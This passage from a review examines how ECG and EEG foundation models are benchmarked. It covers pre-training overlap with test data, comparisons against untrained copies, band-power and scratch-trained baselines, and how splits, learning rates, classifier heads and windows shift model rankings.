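Keeping test data out of pre-training means builders have to leave useful public data unused. The evaluation datasets include PTB-XL and MIMIC-IV-ECG, which alone has 800,035 recordings from 161,352 people. Teams without another large archive lose much more than teams that have one. The latter may lose little, since switching the pre-training data to MIMIC-IV-ECG barely changed average scores in Al-Masud and Strodthoff's experiment.

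Many existing models were pre-trained on CODE-15%, a public Brazilian dataset, and xECG was pre-trained on the larger collection that contains it. BenchECG therefore uses CODE-15% only to fine-tune models to predict age and mortality, and tests them on other datasets.

Chen and colleagues let builders use any data but exclude a result from the ranking when a model's pre-training data directly overlaps with the test dataset. Each model's average rank then covers a different set of tasks. Suppose model A ranks 2nd, 2nd, 8th and 8th on four tasks, while model B ranks 4th on all of them. B has the better average, 4 against 5. If A's builders had pre-trained on the two datasets where A ranks 8th, those results would be excluded and A's average would become 2. The exclusion is meant to stop A from benefiting from that data, but here it moves A ahead of B. In practice, a model may be more likely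 to lose its best results, which would make its average rank worse.

A third approach is to pick test datasets that few models have been trained on. *Brain4FMs* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) did this "whenever possible" for a benchmark of 17 models and 21 datasets. All models can then be tested on the same data, but there may be few suitable datasets left. REVE alone was trained on 92. In forecasting, Meyer and colleagues found that only 6% of 401 datasets, about 24, had never been used to train any of the 22 models. The remaining datasets may also poorly represent the tasks that matter most to clinicians.

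Some overlap is likely to remain. Brain4FMs includes CHB-MIT, although BIOT scored an AUROC of only 0.56 on it, so any advantage from overlap can't have been large. The benchmark also includes both the model EEGPT and EEGMMIDB, a dataset of real and imagined movements that was in EEGPT's pre-training data under the name "PhysioNet-MI". Readers can allow for such cases only if the benchmark's creators name them.

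Wang, Li and colleagues took the fourth approach, keeping the affected rows and marking them. They argue that removing LaBraM would take away a reference point the rest of the field uses, and no LaBraM checkpoint without the overlap exists. A BIOT checkpoint without the overlap does exist, but they used the affected one for all five tasks so that BIOT's scores would describe a single model.

Marking scores affected by the overlap keeps all the information, but readers must decide how much to discount them, and the mark is easily lost when someone copies a score into another table. How much this matters depends on which model benefits. NeurDuo beat BIOT on CHB-MIT even though BIOT's pre-training data overlapped with the test data, which makes NeurDuo's result more convincing. If the overlap had been in NeurDuo's pre-training data instead, a footnote would not have been enough to support its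 lead.

### How much overlap raises a score

The largest estimates come from forecasting. Meyer and colleagues re-examined a benchmark whose creators had unknowingly included three datasets that some models had been trained on. They report that these models' errors on the three datasets were 47% to 184% lower than those of the best models that had not trained on them. On the other datasets, the best foundation model's advantage was only 0.3% to 14%.

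The paper gives no formula for its percentages, which can't be ordinary reductions because an error can't fall by more than 100%. They make sense if they are the difference between the two models' errors divided by the smaller error, which belongs to the model with the overlap. An advantage of 184% would then mean that the other model's error was 2.84 times as large. The model with the overlap would have had errors about 32% to 65% lower than the other model's on the leaked datasets, and at most 12% lower elsewhere.

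That gap is still large, but it comes from comparing different models on different datasets, so some of it may have other causes. Aksu and colleagues (2024) made a closer comparison. They trained a forecasting model called Moirai on a corpus without their test data and compared it with an earlier version whose training data included some of it. According to Meyer and colleagues' summary of the results, the earlier version's average percentage error was lower by 4 points for the small model, 13 for the medium one and 34 for the large one.

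The last figure is somewhat uncertain. Six pairs of scores in the summary table appear under two datasets, shifted by one forecast length, probably because of a copying error. Leaving out one of those datasets reduces the large model's advantage from 34 points to 22. The two training corpora also differed in ways other than the leaked data.

In a November 2026 study, Yang, Sehgal and Bayati found a much smaller effect in Chronos, a family of forecasting models whose training data includes daily rainfall from certain US weather stations. They confirmed, value by value, that 299 stretches of rainfall were in the training files, and compared them with 300 stretches from nearby stations that were not. Chronos did slightly worse on the rainfall it had trained on. Models trained on neither group showed the same pattern, so the stations in the training data were probably harder to forecast. After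 adjusting for difficulty, they estimated that the largest advantage consistent with the data was 5% to 6% of the model's prediction error, measured as cross-entropy. The study could reliably detect only effects of 11.5% or more, so it does not rule out a small benefit.

They also planted leakage by mixing copies of 180 rainfall series into a training set, repeating each one a known number of times. They continued training six models from four families on this set, then checked whether each model had improved more on the planted series than on series it had never seen. Exact copies had a detectable effect after 8 to 80 exposures, depending on the model. For a mid-sized Chronos model, the extra improvement was 2.2% after 10 exposures and 17% after 20. Near-copies had a clear effect only in TimesFM, another family of forecasting models.

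The number of exposures may explain why the first part of the study found so little. The researchers estimated that Chronos's original training included each day of the rainfall records about once, and almost never the same complete stretch. Moirai showed no effect even after 320 exposures, but the researchers could test only its small version, which had also gained least in the experiment by Aksu and colleagues.

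### Whether the estimates apply to ECG and EEG

In forecasting, the values to be predicted are part of the series. A model that memorized the series in pre-training can repeat those values in the test, so leakage there resembles overlap with labels, as in BIOT's case. Most ECG and EEG models are pre-trained without labels. LaBraM could memorize the shape of a recording without learning whether the person noticed a mistake, so leakage should help such models less.

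Some forecasting leakage has no obvious counterpart in medical signals. Meyer and colleagues trained a small model on data that included seven stock indices, among them the German DAX and the American Dow Jones, and had it forecast the S&P 500 in 2020. The model had never seen the S&P 500, but its error up to the start of May was about 12% lower when the training data ran through the 2020 crash. The crash moved all the markets at once. Different patients' ECGs or EEGs don't usually share events like this, so the main indirect route for leakage is through other recordings of the same person.

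Repeated exposure, however, could make the problem worse. NeurDuo trained on each window of its corpus 16 times, and because the windows overlapped by half, it trained on most moments 32 times. That is within the range at which planted copies began to affect forecasting models. The comparison is loose, because the planted copies made up 19% of a small training set and came last in training, both of which make memorising easier. Many EEG models are also small, which may slow memorising, since the larger Chronos model memorised faster than the smaller one. Even so, EEG models may not have had the low exposure that probably protected Chronos.

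None of these forecasting experiments measures the effect in ECG or EEG. The LaBraM and BIOT cases can't be used to measure it either, unless each model is compared with a version pre-trained without the test data. The most direct test would be to pre-train one architecture twice, once with the test recordings and once with the same number of hours of recordings from elsewhere.

BIOT allows an easier but less exact test. Its builders released one checkpoint that was pre-trained on CHB-MIT and one that was not, and Chen and colleagues include both in their benchmark. The two also differ in their other training data, so a higher CHB-MIT score for the first checkpoint would not be enough to show leakage. But if its lead over the second were much larger on CHB-MIT than on seizure datasets that neither was trained on, the difference would give a rough estimate of how much the overlap raised its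 CHB-MIT score.

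## Whether pre-trained models beat simple baselines and untrained copies

Comparing pre-trained models only with each other may be of little use, even if they learned from the same recordings and none of the test data leaked into pre-training. Suppose a fictitious model A really is better than model B at motor imagery, by 60 to 57. If a simple classifier scores 63 on the same recordings, nobody should use A or B for that task. A results table therefore needs a floor, a score that a pre-trained model must exceed before its rank among other pre-trained models matters.

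### Three floors

Researchers use three main floors:

- An untrained copy has the model's architecture but random weights. Researchers can freeze it and train a linear classifier on its outputs, or train the whole copy on the labelled data.
- Classical features are quantities that specialists chose by hand. For EEG, the usual choice is band power, here the logarithm of the signal's power in each of five frequency bands between 0.5 and 75 Hz. Twenty electrodes give 100 numbers, which go into a linear classifier.
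- A strong network trained from scratch learns only from the labelled data of the task. Unlike an untrained copy, it can have whatever architecture suits the signal best.

An untrained network can rival a pre-trained one even when its weights are frozen. Its random filters turn a recording into hundreds of numbers that all depend on the signal. If two conditions look very different in the raw trace, many of these numbers will differ too, and the linear classifier only has to learn which ones.

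Comparison with an untrained copy matters most for claims about a pre-training method, which should at least beat no pre-training. A hospital choosing software should care more about the other two baselines, because a small network or a model using a hundred hand-picked features may perform just as well as the pre-trained model.

### Six EEG models against all three floors

In October 2026, Jeon and colleagues tested six EEG models against all three floors. Five were public: CBraMod, LaBraM, EEGPT, LUNA and LuMamba, which combines LUNA's approach to electrode layouts with a state space model. The sixth was their own model, whose failure had prompted the study. On Lee2019, a two-class motor imagery dataset, it scored an AUROC of 0.507, barely better than guessing, while band power reached 0.741. They later traced part of the problem to a coding error that made filters meant to pick out rhythms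 between 2 and 100 Hz let through almost nothing above 1 Hz.

All six models received the same splits and five-second windows. For the frozen tests, the researchers averaged a model's outputs over the window and trained a linear classifier on the result. They used the layer that did best on validation data. The table gives the scores on four tasks, with the pre-trained model first and its untrained copy second. The P300 is a brief wave that appears about 0.3 seconds after a stimulus the person was waiting for. Macro-F1 is a score that penalises both missed cases and false alarms, averaged over classes.

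| Model | P300 (AUROC) | Sleep staging (balanced accuracy) | Emotion (macro-F1) | Motor imagery (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBraMod | 0.768 / 0.703 | 0.596 / 0.461 | 0.165 / 0.139 | 0.344 / 0.288 |
| LaBraM | 0.742 / 0.684 | 0.527 / 0.479 | 0.168 / 0.136 | 0.354 / 0.301 |
| EEGPT | 0.588 / 0.641 | 0.552 / 0.584 | 0.151 / 0.154 | 0.278 / 0.379 |
| LUNA | 0.615 / 0.568 | 0.568 / 0.593 | 0.165 / 0.174 | 0.316 / 0.344 |
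| LuMamba | 0.628 / 0.581 | 0.565 / 0.601 | 0.162 / 0.167 | – |
| The researchers' own | 0.795 / 0.763 | 0.366 / 0.360 | 0.147 / 0.142 | 0.370 / 0.365 |
| Band power (rounded) | 0.59 | 0.51 to 0.52 | 0.18 to 0.19 | about 0.515 |

No pre-trained model beat band power on emotion or motor imagery. The motor imagery result is much stronger, because the best model trails by more than 14 points. EEGNet, a small network from 2018, reached 0.552 on the same split when trained from scratch, so the recordings held usable information. On emotion, LaBraM trails band power by only a point or two, and band power is only about six points better than guessing.

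On both sleep and emotion, the untrained copies of EEGPT, LUNA and LuMamba scored higher than the pre-trained versions. These are three of the six models, and three of the five public ones. But an untrained copy's score depends on its random weights. On three other datasets, two untrained copies of the same architecture differed by 3 points on average, which is about as much as the untrained copies led by on sleep. The results therefore suggest that pre-training added nothing measurable for these three models, but not that it did harm. By contrast, pre-training raised CBraMod's score on sleep by 13.5 points.

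A model can beat a simple baseline without beating its own untrained copy, or the reverse. EEGPT beat band power on sleep but not its untrained copy, so pre-training can't explain the result. CBraMod beat its untrained copy on motor imagery by almost 6 points, so pre-training helped, but band power was still far more accurate. Band power is a weak baseline for the P300 because it measures the strength of rhythms and not the timing of a single wave.

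The pre-trained models did better after fine-tuning. The next table compares the best fine-tuned model on each of five datasets with band power and with EEGNet trained from scratch. The motor imagery scores on BCI IV 2a are accuracies on new people, and the rest are AUROCs.

| Dataset | Band power | EEGNet | Best fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| APAVA (Alzheimer's disease) | 0.951–0.985 | 0.723 | 0.959 (EEGPT) |
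| BCI IV 2a (motor imagery, four classes) | 0.484–0.491 | 0.482 | 0.351 (CBraMod) |
| Lee2019 (motor imagery, two classes) | 0.733–0.743 | 0.796 | 0.848 (CBraMod) |
| TUSL (slowing of the EEG) | 0.645–0.690 | 0.535 | 0.758 (CBraMod) |
| TUAB (abnormal EEG) | 0.853–0.855 | 0.863 | 0.874 (LaBraM) |

The best foundation model beats both the simple baseline and the untrained copy on the last three datasets, though by only about a point on TUAB. The column also favors the foundation models because it shows only the best of six on each dataset.

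To measure what pre-training contributed, Jeon and colleagues also trained the untrained copies in full. Over five training runs, the average gain from pre-training was positive for 23 of the 30 pairs of model and dataset, but only five gains exceeded twice the standard deviation between runs. Two of those five were for the researchers' own model, and another two were on TUAB, where the pre-training data may overlap with the test data. The fifth, CBraMod's 23.7-point gain on Lee2019, was the only clear gain for a public model on data without this possible overlap. In the one clear loss, pre-trained LUNA scored 29 points below the copy without pre-training on APAVA, whose test set has four people.

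Two standard deviations is a strict threshold for an average of five runs. An ordinary 95% interval excludes zero for nine pairs, seven of which are gains. If pre-training made no difference, we would expect about 15 of the 30 averages to be positive, but 23 are. The 30 results suggest a small average benefit of about 3 points, which varies greatly between models.

### An untrained network that reads ECGs

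*Position* (Berger, Prakah-Asante and colleagues, 2026) compares pre-trained ECG models with untrained copies. The latest version covers five pre-training methods: CLOCS, MERL, D-BETA, HeartLang and KED. HeartLang fills gaps in signals it has divided into heartbeat-like "words", and KED learns from ECGs with reports enriched by a language model. All five learned from MIMIC-IV-ECG, so the comparison avoids the usual differences between training datasets. The researchers used released checkpoints for four methods and trained CLOCS themselves.

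The researchers froze every model and trained a linear classifier for each diagnosis. Their baseline was a ResNet-18, a common convolutional network, with random weights. The table shows macro-AUROC for classifiers trained on all the labelled training data. The first four rows use different sets of labels from PTB-XL, and the SUPER set has five broad diagnostic groups. CPSC2018 and CSN also cover rhythm and the shape of the waves, while EchoNext's labels are structural heart problems found by ultrasound.

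| Dataset | Untrained | CLOCS | HeartLang | KED | MERL | D-BETA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PTB-XL SUPER | 0.861 | 0.821 | 0.824 | 0.909 | 0.901 | 0.893 |
| PTB-XL SUB | 0.834 | 0.803 | 0.836 | 0.920 | 0.905 | 0.899 |
| PTB-XL FORM | 0.756 | 0.715 | 0.707 | 0.851 | 0.853 | 0.845 |
| PTB-XL RHYTHM | 0.787 | 0.810 | 0.854 | 0.959 | 0.903 | 0.968 |
| CPSC2018 | 0.850 | 0.802 | 0.849 | 0.952 | 0.927 | 0.958 |
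| CSN | 0.763 | 0.809 | 0.791 | 0.910 | 0.862 | 0.947 |
| EchoNext | 0.773 | 0.714 | 0.736 | 0.766 | 0.791 | 0.774 |

The untrained network beats CLOCS on five of the seven rows and roughly matches or beats HeartLang on five. Berger and colleagues conclude more broadly that an untrained encoder matches state-of-the-art pre-training on many tasks. This roughly holds for EchoNext, where the best pre-trained method beats the untrained network by less than 2 points. On the other six rows, the best method leads by 5 to 18 points, a substantial gain from pre-training.

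The three methods that score above the floor on those six rows were all trained with written reports, while CLOCS and HeartLang were trained on signals alone. The reports contain diagnoses much like the ones in the tests, so training with them is close to training on labels. The reports contain less information about heart structure, which may be why the same three models gain so little on EchoNext.

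The untrained network used as the floor is also not an exact copy of each model. When the researchers tried 36 untrained encoders with different designs and preprocessing, the ResNets averaged 0.87 on PTB-XL SUPER and the Transformers 0.76. HeartLang, a Transformer, scored 0.824, which is below the untrained ResNets' average but probably above what an untrained Transformer like it would achieve. Its pre-training may well have helped, but not enough to make up for its architecture. CLOCS may have scored lower because a team other than its creators retrained it.

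Berger and colleagues surveyed 28 papers on ECG representations, 11 of which compared their model with an untrained encoder. The 11 include the papers that introduced CLOCS and MERL, but not those that introduced KED, HeartLang or D-BETA. The practice may be spreading. *MS-ECG-FM* (2026), which presents a new ECG model, follows Berger and colleagues' recommendation and compares its encoder with an untrained copy.

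### The evidence that pre-training helps

EEG-Arena reports much better results for foundation models. Chen and colleagues ranked them against 25 supervised baselines, separately for bipolar channels, which record the difference between two electrodes, and for all other inputs. With non-bipolar inputs, REVE-Base, the smallest ST-EEGFormer and two other foundation models ranked well ahead of the baselines. With bipolar inputs, versions of BIOT had the best average ranks. SleepEEGNet, a network designed for sleep staging, finished in the top five most often, partly because it could be run on more tasks than competing models.

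These baselines are a serious test because many are specialised for one task, such as motor imagery or seizures. But 24 of the 25 are neural networks, and the other is a sleep-staging tool. The benchmark therefore has no simple band-power baseline for motor imagery or emotion, where band power did best in the smaller study. Ranks also don't show how far one model is ahead of another.

For ten of the models, Chen and colleagues compared full fine-tuning with fully training an untrained copy, which has the same architecture but starts from random weights. They did this with between 2% and 100% of the labelled training data. The average gain from pre-training rose from 0.4 points with 2% of the labels to 8.2 points with all of them. With at least a quarter of the labels, all ten models gained. This is the best evidence that pre-training itself helps EEG models, because the two versions share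 the same architecture.

In *Benchmarking ECG FMs*, Al-Masud, Lopez Alcaraz and Strodthoff (2025) tested eight ECG foundation models on 26 tasks from 12 public datasets. Their main baseline was an S4 network with 2.2 million parameters, trained from scratch. One of the eight models was their own, ECG-CPC, which has 3.8 million parameters and learned from 10.7 million ECGs in three weeks on one graphics processor.

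After fine-tuning, ECGFounder, ECG-JEPA and ECG-CPC often scored significantly higher than the S4 baseline at reading adult ECGs. Four of the other five models generally did not beat it. No model significantly beat it at predicting deterioration, death or admission to intensive care. When the researchers froze the foundation models, the best ones only matched the baseline on adult ECGs.

In the published scores, the three leading models gain mostly on the two smallest datasets. Their average macro-AUROC over the 11 adult tasks is 0.8 to 1.1 points above the baseline's, and roughly two thirds to three quarters of that lead comes from PTB, with 549 recordings, and CPSC-Extra, with 3,441. On the other nine tasks, the average lead is about 0.3 points. ECG-JEPA's lead should count for even less, because its pre-training data included three of the test datasets.

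A benefit concentrated in small datasets is what pre-training promises, and Al-Masud and colleagues measured it directly on EchoNext. They trained each model on ever smaller parts of the dataset and fitted a curve to its error, in which N is the number of labelled ECGs and C, α and L₀ are constants:

error = C · N^(−α) + L₀

They used the curves to calculate how many labelled ECGs a pre-trained model needs to match the baseline. The results below are for a baseline with 250 to 1,000 labelled ECGs.

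| Model | Share of the baseline's labels needed | Improvement in label efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| ECGFounder | 30% to 62% | 1.6 to 3.3 times |
| ECG-JEPA | 11% to 42% | 2.4 to 9 times |
| ECG-CPC | 21% to 40% | 2.5 to 4.8 times |

The paper's headline improvement of 3.3 to 9 times uses the best end of each model's range. Even the lower figures are a useful reduction in labeling where a cardiologist has to supply every label, though they come from a single dataset. With all of EchoNext's labels, the advantage mostly disappears. ECGFounder and ECG-JEPA both score 0.817, slightly below the baseline's 0.819, while ECG-CPC scores 0.831.

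### Why the studies reach different answers

Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of baseline. Both ECG studies include PTB-XL SUPER, where a frozen, untrained ResNet scores 0.861 and frozen MERL scores 0.901, so MERL's pre-training looks worthwhile. Fine-tuned MERL reaches 0.930, but S4 trained from scratch reaches 0.932, so a hospital with that many labels has no reason to prefer MERL. The two teams used different classifiers and preprocessing, which could shift these scores by a point or so, but the order is plausible.

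A pre-trained model's lead also depends on how strong the scratch-trained network is. Al-Masud and colleagues used two supervised baselines, S4 and Net1D, and Net1D has the same architecture as ECGFounder. On the ten adult tasks with a published fine-tuning score for Net1D, ECGFounder beats Net1D by an average of 2.9 points but S4 by only 0.8. The lead over Net1D measures what pre-training added to this architecture, while the lead over S4 is closer to what a hospital would gain from using ECGFounder.

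Freezing a model puts it at a disadvantage against a network that can adapt fully. In the EEG study, averaging the frozen models' outputs may have added to this disadvantage. CBraMod and LaBraM produce a separate output for each electrode and moment, and Jeon and colleagues averaged these. Imagining a hand movement changes the rhythms mainly on one side of the head, and averaging blurs that difference, while band power keeps separate numbers for each electrode. The researchers also tried a trainable weighted average, but only on LUNA and their own model, where it gave slightly lower scores. On Lee2019, CBraMod scored at most 0.545 when frozen and 0.848 after fine-tuning with its own classifier head, and the head may account for part of the increase.

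The EEG study also lost information by using short windows. For sleep staging, it used only the middle five seconds of each 30-second period, although the label describes all 30 seconds and CBraMod was trained on 30-second windows. Band power was computed from the same five seconds, so the comparison was fair, but the result may not hold for normal sleep staging. Short windows can work well if predictions from the whole recording are combined. Al-Masud and colleagues cut ten-second ECGs into four pieces and averaged the predictions, which worked better than using all ten seconds at once.

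The choice of learning rates can make pre-training look more or less useful than it is. Jeon and colleagues trained the untrained copies at ten times the rate they used for pre-trained models, because random weights have further to move and a shared rate would have exaggerated the benefit of pre-training. If EEG-Arena's standard training procedure used one rate for both, some of the 8.2-point gain could come from undertrained copies. Poor training settings can also hide what a pre-trained model has learned. Two ECG models, HuBERT-ECG and ECG-FM, failed to train unless the layers nearer the input had lower learning rates. A similar problem may explain the low EEG scores on BCI IV 2a, where the best fine-tuned model reached only 0.351. Lahiri and colleagues reported 0.54 on that dataset for their own model, though possibly with a different split.

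The choice of models may be the biggest reason the two studies differ. Jeon and colleagues tested six models, which did not include REVE-Base and ST-EEGFormer, two of the leaders in EEG-Arena. In their study, pre-training added an average of 9.6 points for CBraMod and 7.3 for LaBraM, close to EEG-Arena's 8.2. LUNA and LuMamba lower the average because both did slightly worse with pre-training. The two studies' results for particular models are therefore closer than their conclusions suggest.

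Two other EEG benchmarks fall between these positions. In EEG-Bench, Kastrati and colleagues found that simpler models were often still competitive on clinical tasks, particularly when the training and test data came from different settings. *Are EEG Foundation Models Worth It?* (2026), the paper that introduced ST-EEGFormer, reports that fine-tuned foundation models did well with plenty of data from many people, but often failed to significantly beat small networks or classical methods when data was scarce.

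This last result fits EEG-Arena, where pre-training added almost nothing with 2% of the labels. Jeon and colleagues also found no general advantage for frozen pre-trained models when they cut the labels to 10%. On ECG, by contrast, pre-training helped more when labels were scarce. In the study by Berger and colleagues, D-BETA beat the untrained network by an average of 9 points across the seven rows with all the labels, and by 15 points with 1% of them.

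Written reports may account for some of this contrast between ECG and EEG models, since an ECG model can learn about diagnoses from them before it is trained on any labels. They can't account for all of it, because ECG-JEPA and ECG-CPC also reduced the number of labels needed after learning from signals alone. ECGs are also more uniform. Almost every hospital records them with the same twelve leads, whereas an EEG model may have to adapt to a new electrode layout and a new task at once. A clinic with a few hundred labelled recordings has good reason to try a foundation model if they are ECGs, but much less reason if they are EEGs.

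## How splits, tuning and other test choices change the ranking

Published scores for the same pre-trained CBraMod weights range from 0.29 to 0.47 on BCI IV 2a, a dataset in which nine people imagine four kinds of movement and guessing would score 0.25. The spread comes from differences in the evaluation protocol. These differences make scores from different papers incomparable, and they can also change the ranking of models because they often affect one model's score much more than another's.

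The table follows CBraMod through four of these choices. Jeon and colleagues measured the first three changes and Xiong and colleagues the last.

| Change to the protocol | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen model: pick the layer on test data instead of validation data | 0.300 | 0.343 |
| Frozen model: test on people who also appear in training | 0.300 | 0.344 |
| Fine-tuned model: choose the learning rate for this model | 0.363 | 0.440 |
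| Fine-tuned model: use a larger classifier head | 0.355 | 0.470 |

Even the smallest of these changes is worth more than the three points by which the fictitious model A beat model B.

### What the model receives

Before giving a recording to a model, researchers filter it, resample it, choose the electrodes and rescale the voltages, a step called normalisation. Lahiri and colleagues subtract each channel's mean, divide by its standard deviation and clip anything beyond 15 standard deviations. A pre-trained model works best on numbers in the range it was trained on, and benchmarks start from very different ranges. *EEG-Bench* (Kastrati, Bürki and colleagues, 2025) keeps signals in microvolts, while Xiong and colleagues convert them to volts, which makes every number a million times smaller. Both teams then have to rescale the signals to suit each model, and a mistake in that step could make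 a good model look useless.

Unfamiliar electrodes can similarly lower a model's score. Kastrati and colleagues fine-tuned LaBraM to stage sleep from three channels absent from its pre-training data. It reached a balanced accuracy of 0.192, where guessing among the six labels would give 0.167. A linear classifier on hand-made features scored 0.671 on the same task, so the recordings did contain the information needed. In the benchmark of Xiong and colleagues, LaBraM scored 0.699 on HMC, another sleep dataset. HMC has five labels instead of six and may be easier, but the 50-point difference is probably due more to the input than to the patients. Kastrati and colleagues suspect that the channels are also why the other two foundation models did no better than guessing.

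Window length also suits some models better than others. Jeon and colleagues used five-second windows, the same length used to pre-train LUNA and LuMamba, whereas CBraMod was pre-trained on windows six times as long. CBraMod still beat LUNA on three of the four added tasks and tied on emotion, so the mismatch didn't determine the ranking, though it may have narrowed CBraMod's lead.

### Who is in the test set

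Subject-disjoint splits matter because EEG and ECG recordings carry stable personal features, such as the effect of a person's skull on the signal or the position of their heart. If the same people appear in the training and test sets, a model can use these features to recognise them. How much this helps depends on the label.

Suppose a dataset has 100 people, half of them with dementia, and 20 windows from each. If researchers split the 2,000 windows at random into training and test sets, nearly everyone will have windows in both. A model that has learned only to tell the 100 people apart can then match test windows to people whose diagnoses were in the training data and score close to 100%, but it would do no better than chance on new patients. Estimating blood pressure from PPG carries a similar risk. Many people's readings stay near their own average, so a model can do well by recognising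 the wearer and predicting that average.

Having the same people in the training and test data is less of a problem for motor imagery. Every participant imagines all four movements, so identifying the person doesn't reveal which movement they are imagining. The overlap can help only by letting the model learn how each movement looks in that person's EEG.

Jeon and colleagues measured this milder effect by scoring the same frozen checkpoints on BCI IV 2a both ways. The table also includes their two baselines.

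| Model | New people | People also in training |
|---|---|---|
| CBraMod | 0.300 | 0.344 |
| LaBraM | 0.327 | 0.354 |
| EEGPT | 0.281 | 0.278 |
| LUNA | 0.311 | 0.316 |
| The researchers' own | 0.338 | 0.370 |
| Band power | 0.484–0.491 | 0.514–0.516 |
| EEGNet, trained from scratch | 0.482 | 0.552 |

When tested on familiar people instead of new ones, the five pre-trained models gained about 2 points on average and EEGNet gained 7, which changed the ranking. EEGNet was level with band power on new people but led it by almost 4 points on familiar people. CBraMod also moved ahead of LUNA.

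These gains are a poor guide to how much overlap would raise scores on a diagnosis task. The labels differ, and the frozen models captured little of the motor imagery signal, so they had little to adapt to each person.

Researchers sometimes let the same people appear in both training and test data because earlier papers did. Xiong and colleagues warn that this inflates scores, and they separate people in most of their datasets. But they keep the overlap for the emotion datasets SEED and SEED-V so that their results stay comparable with older ones.

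### How the answer is read out

The classifier head combines a model's outputs for different electrodes and moments into a single answer. Average pooling takes their mean, and attention pooling takes a weighted mean with learned weights. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) is a small neural network that can combine the outputs in more complicated ways.

Lahiri and colleagues fine-tuned the PRISM checkpoint that had learned from the wider corpus with each of these heads. The scores are balanced accuracies.

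| Task | Average pooling | Attention pooling | MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor imagery (BCI IV 2a) | 0.389 | 0.410 | 0.543 |
| Motor imagery (PhysioNet) | 0.627 | – | 0.640 |
| Dementia (ADFTD) | 0.527 | 0.485 | 0.545 |
| Mental arithmetic (EEGMAT) | 0.607 | 0.636 | 0.648 |
| Sleep staging (HMC) | 0.705 | 0.707 | 0.673 |
| Pathology (Siena) | 0.787 | 0.737 | 0.738 |

On BCI IV 2a, a motor imagery dataset, changing only the classification head moved the score by 15.4 points. No head was best on every dataset. Average pooling led by 5 points on Siena, and both pooling methods beat the MLP on sleep staging. Lahiri and colleagues suggest that sleep stages and the Siena labels depend on coarse features that survive averaging. For motor imagery, averaging blurs the difference between signals from the left and right sides of the scalp.

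CBraMod's 11.5-point gain in the opening table has a similar cause. Xiong and colleagues replaced average pooling with a larger head that reads each output separately. The same change added only 3.5 points on PhysioNet's motor imagery data. Xiong and colleagues still used average pooling for their main results, to compare the pre-trained models without interference from the head.

Researchers also decide how much of the model to train, and in what order. Lahiri and colleagues compared four strategies: training everything at once, training only the last layer and the head, leaving the model frozen, and a two-stage recipe like REVE's, which starts with the head alone. The best and worst strategies were 2 to 5 points apart on five of the six tasks, but 12.5 points apart on Siena. Training everything at once scored 0.738 there, while the two-stage recipe scored 0.613, slightly less than the frozen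 model. But the two-stage recipe did best on the dementia and sleep tasks.

### Choosing the layer and the learning rate

A frozen test can use the output of any of a model's layers, and the last is not always the most useful, so researchers test several and report one. If they choose the layer with the highest score on the test data, that score tends to be too high because it was picked partly for its random error. If twelve layers were equally good and their scores had independent errors with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest score would be 3.3 points too high on average. Layers of the same model tend to make similar errors, so the real effect should be smaller.

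Jeon and colleagues measured the effect of using test data instead of validation data to choose the layer, for six models on three datasets, with and without pre-training. It raised the score by 0.034 on average over the 36 combinations. About three quarters of the total gain came from APAVA, the Alzheimer's dataset with four people in its test set. The average gain on the two motor imagery datasets was only 0.013.

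Picking layers this way also favours pre-training. In the published figures, it added an average of 0.047 to the scores of pre-trained models and 0.021 to those of their untrained copies, so a team that did this would have overstated the benefit of pre-training by about 0.026.

Choosing on validation data can lead to a poor choice when there is little of it. For LuMamba on APAVA, the layer that did best on validation data scored 13.9 points below the output layer on the test data. The lower score is still the fair one to report, because someone using the model would have had only the validation data to choose with. Similarly, a team can fairly report the last training step or the one that did best on validation data, but choosing the step with the highest test score would again inflate the result through luck.

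The learning rate sets how far the weights move at each step of training. Jeon and colleagues fine-tuned all pre-trained models at one rate, then measured how this affected test scores. For five models on three datasets, they tried three rates and kept the one with the lowest validation loss. Test scores rose by 0.031 on average, though each figure comes from a single training run.

Average gains ranged from 0.3 points for EEGPT to 7.0 for the researchers' own model, with LaBraM gaining 1.5, CBraMod 2.5 and LUNA 4.3. Even so, the order of the five models stayed the same on APAVA and BCI IV 2a. On Lee2019, the two-class motor imagery dataset, only LaBraM and LUNA changed places.

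That one swap illustrates the danger of tuning only some of the models:

| Learning rates on Lee2019 | LaBraM | LUNA | LUNA's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same rate for both | 0.578 | 0.584 | +0.6 points |
| Only LUNA tuned | 0.578 | 0.631 | +5.3 points |
| Both tuned | 0.634 | 0.631 | −0.3 points |

A team introducing LUNA could have reported a clear win by tuning it and running LaBraM at a default learning rate. When both models are tuned with equal care, neither clearly wins. Results tables rarely include enough detail for readers to tell whether the models were tuned equally.

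### Two benchmarks and two rankings

The examples so far changed one test choice at a time. Lahiri and colleagues compared two whole benchmarks, EEG-Bench and EEG-FM-Bench, and found that their combined differences can reverse a ranking. They list the scores of four models on two motor imagery datasets under each benchmark's protocol.

| Dataset and benchmark | PRISM | REVE | CBraMod | LaBraM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
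| BCI IV 2a, EEG-Bench | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| BCI IV 2a, EEG-FM-Bench | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| PhysioNet, EEG-Bench | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| PhysioNet, EEG-FM-Bench | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.49 |

On BCI IV 2a, LaBraM scores 13 points below REVE in EEG-Bench but 5 points above it in EEG-FM-Bench. PRISM ranks first in both, but the order of the other three models reverses.

According to the paper's abstract, these reversals are as large as 24 points. That figure matches the rise in LaBraM's score on PhysioNet, from 0.25 to 0.49, rather than a change in the gap between two models. The largest change in a gap in the table is 18 points, between LaBraM and REVE on BCI IV 2a. On PhysioNet, all four models score 19 to 27 points higher under EEG-FM-Bench, and most of that rise is shared, so it has little effect on their order. LaBraM and CBraMod also score so close to chance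 under EEG-Bench that their order there means little.

Lahiri and colleagues give six reasons for the discrepancies. Four of them describe what the benchmarks do differently:

| Choice | EEG-Bench | EEG-FM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Training and validation data | Random windows, so one person can be in both | Different people in each |
| Training step reported | The best on validation data | The last |
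| Window | 3 seconds | 4 seconds |
| Normalisation | One scheme | Another scheme |

The remaining two items differ from the others. On classifier heads and fine-tuning, Lahiri and colleagues mainly compare the scores that builders report for their own models with scores from a standard benchmark. That comparison cannot explain why two standard benchmarks disagree. The last item is a claim that the other factors interact.

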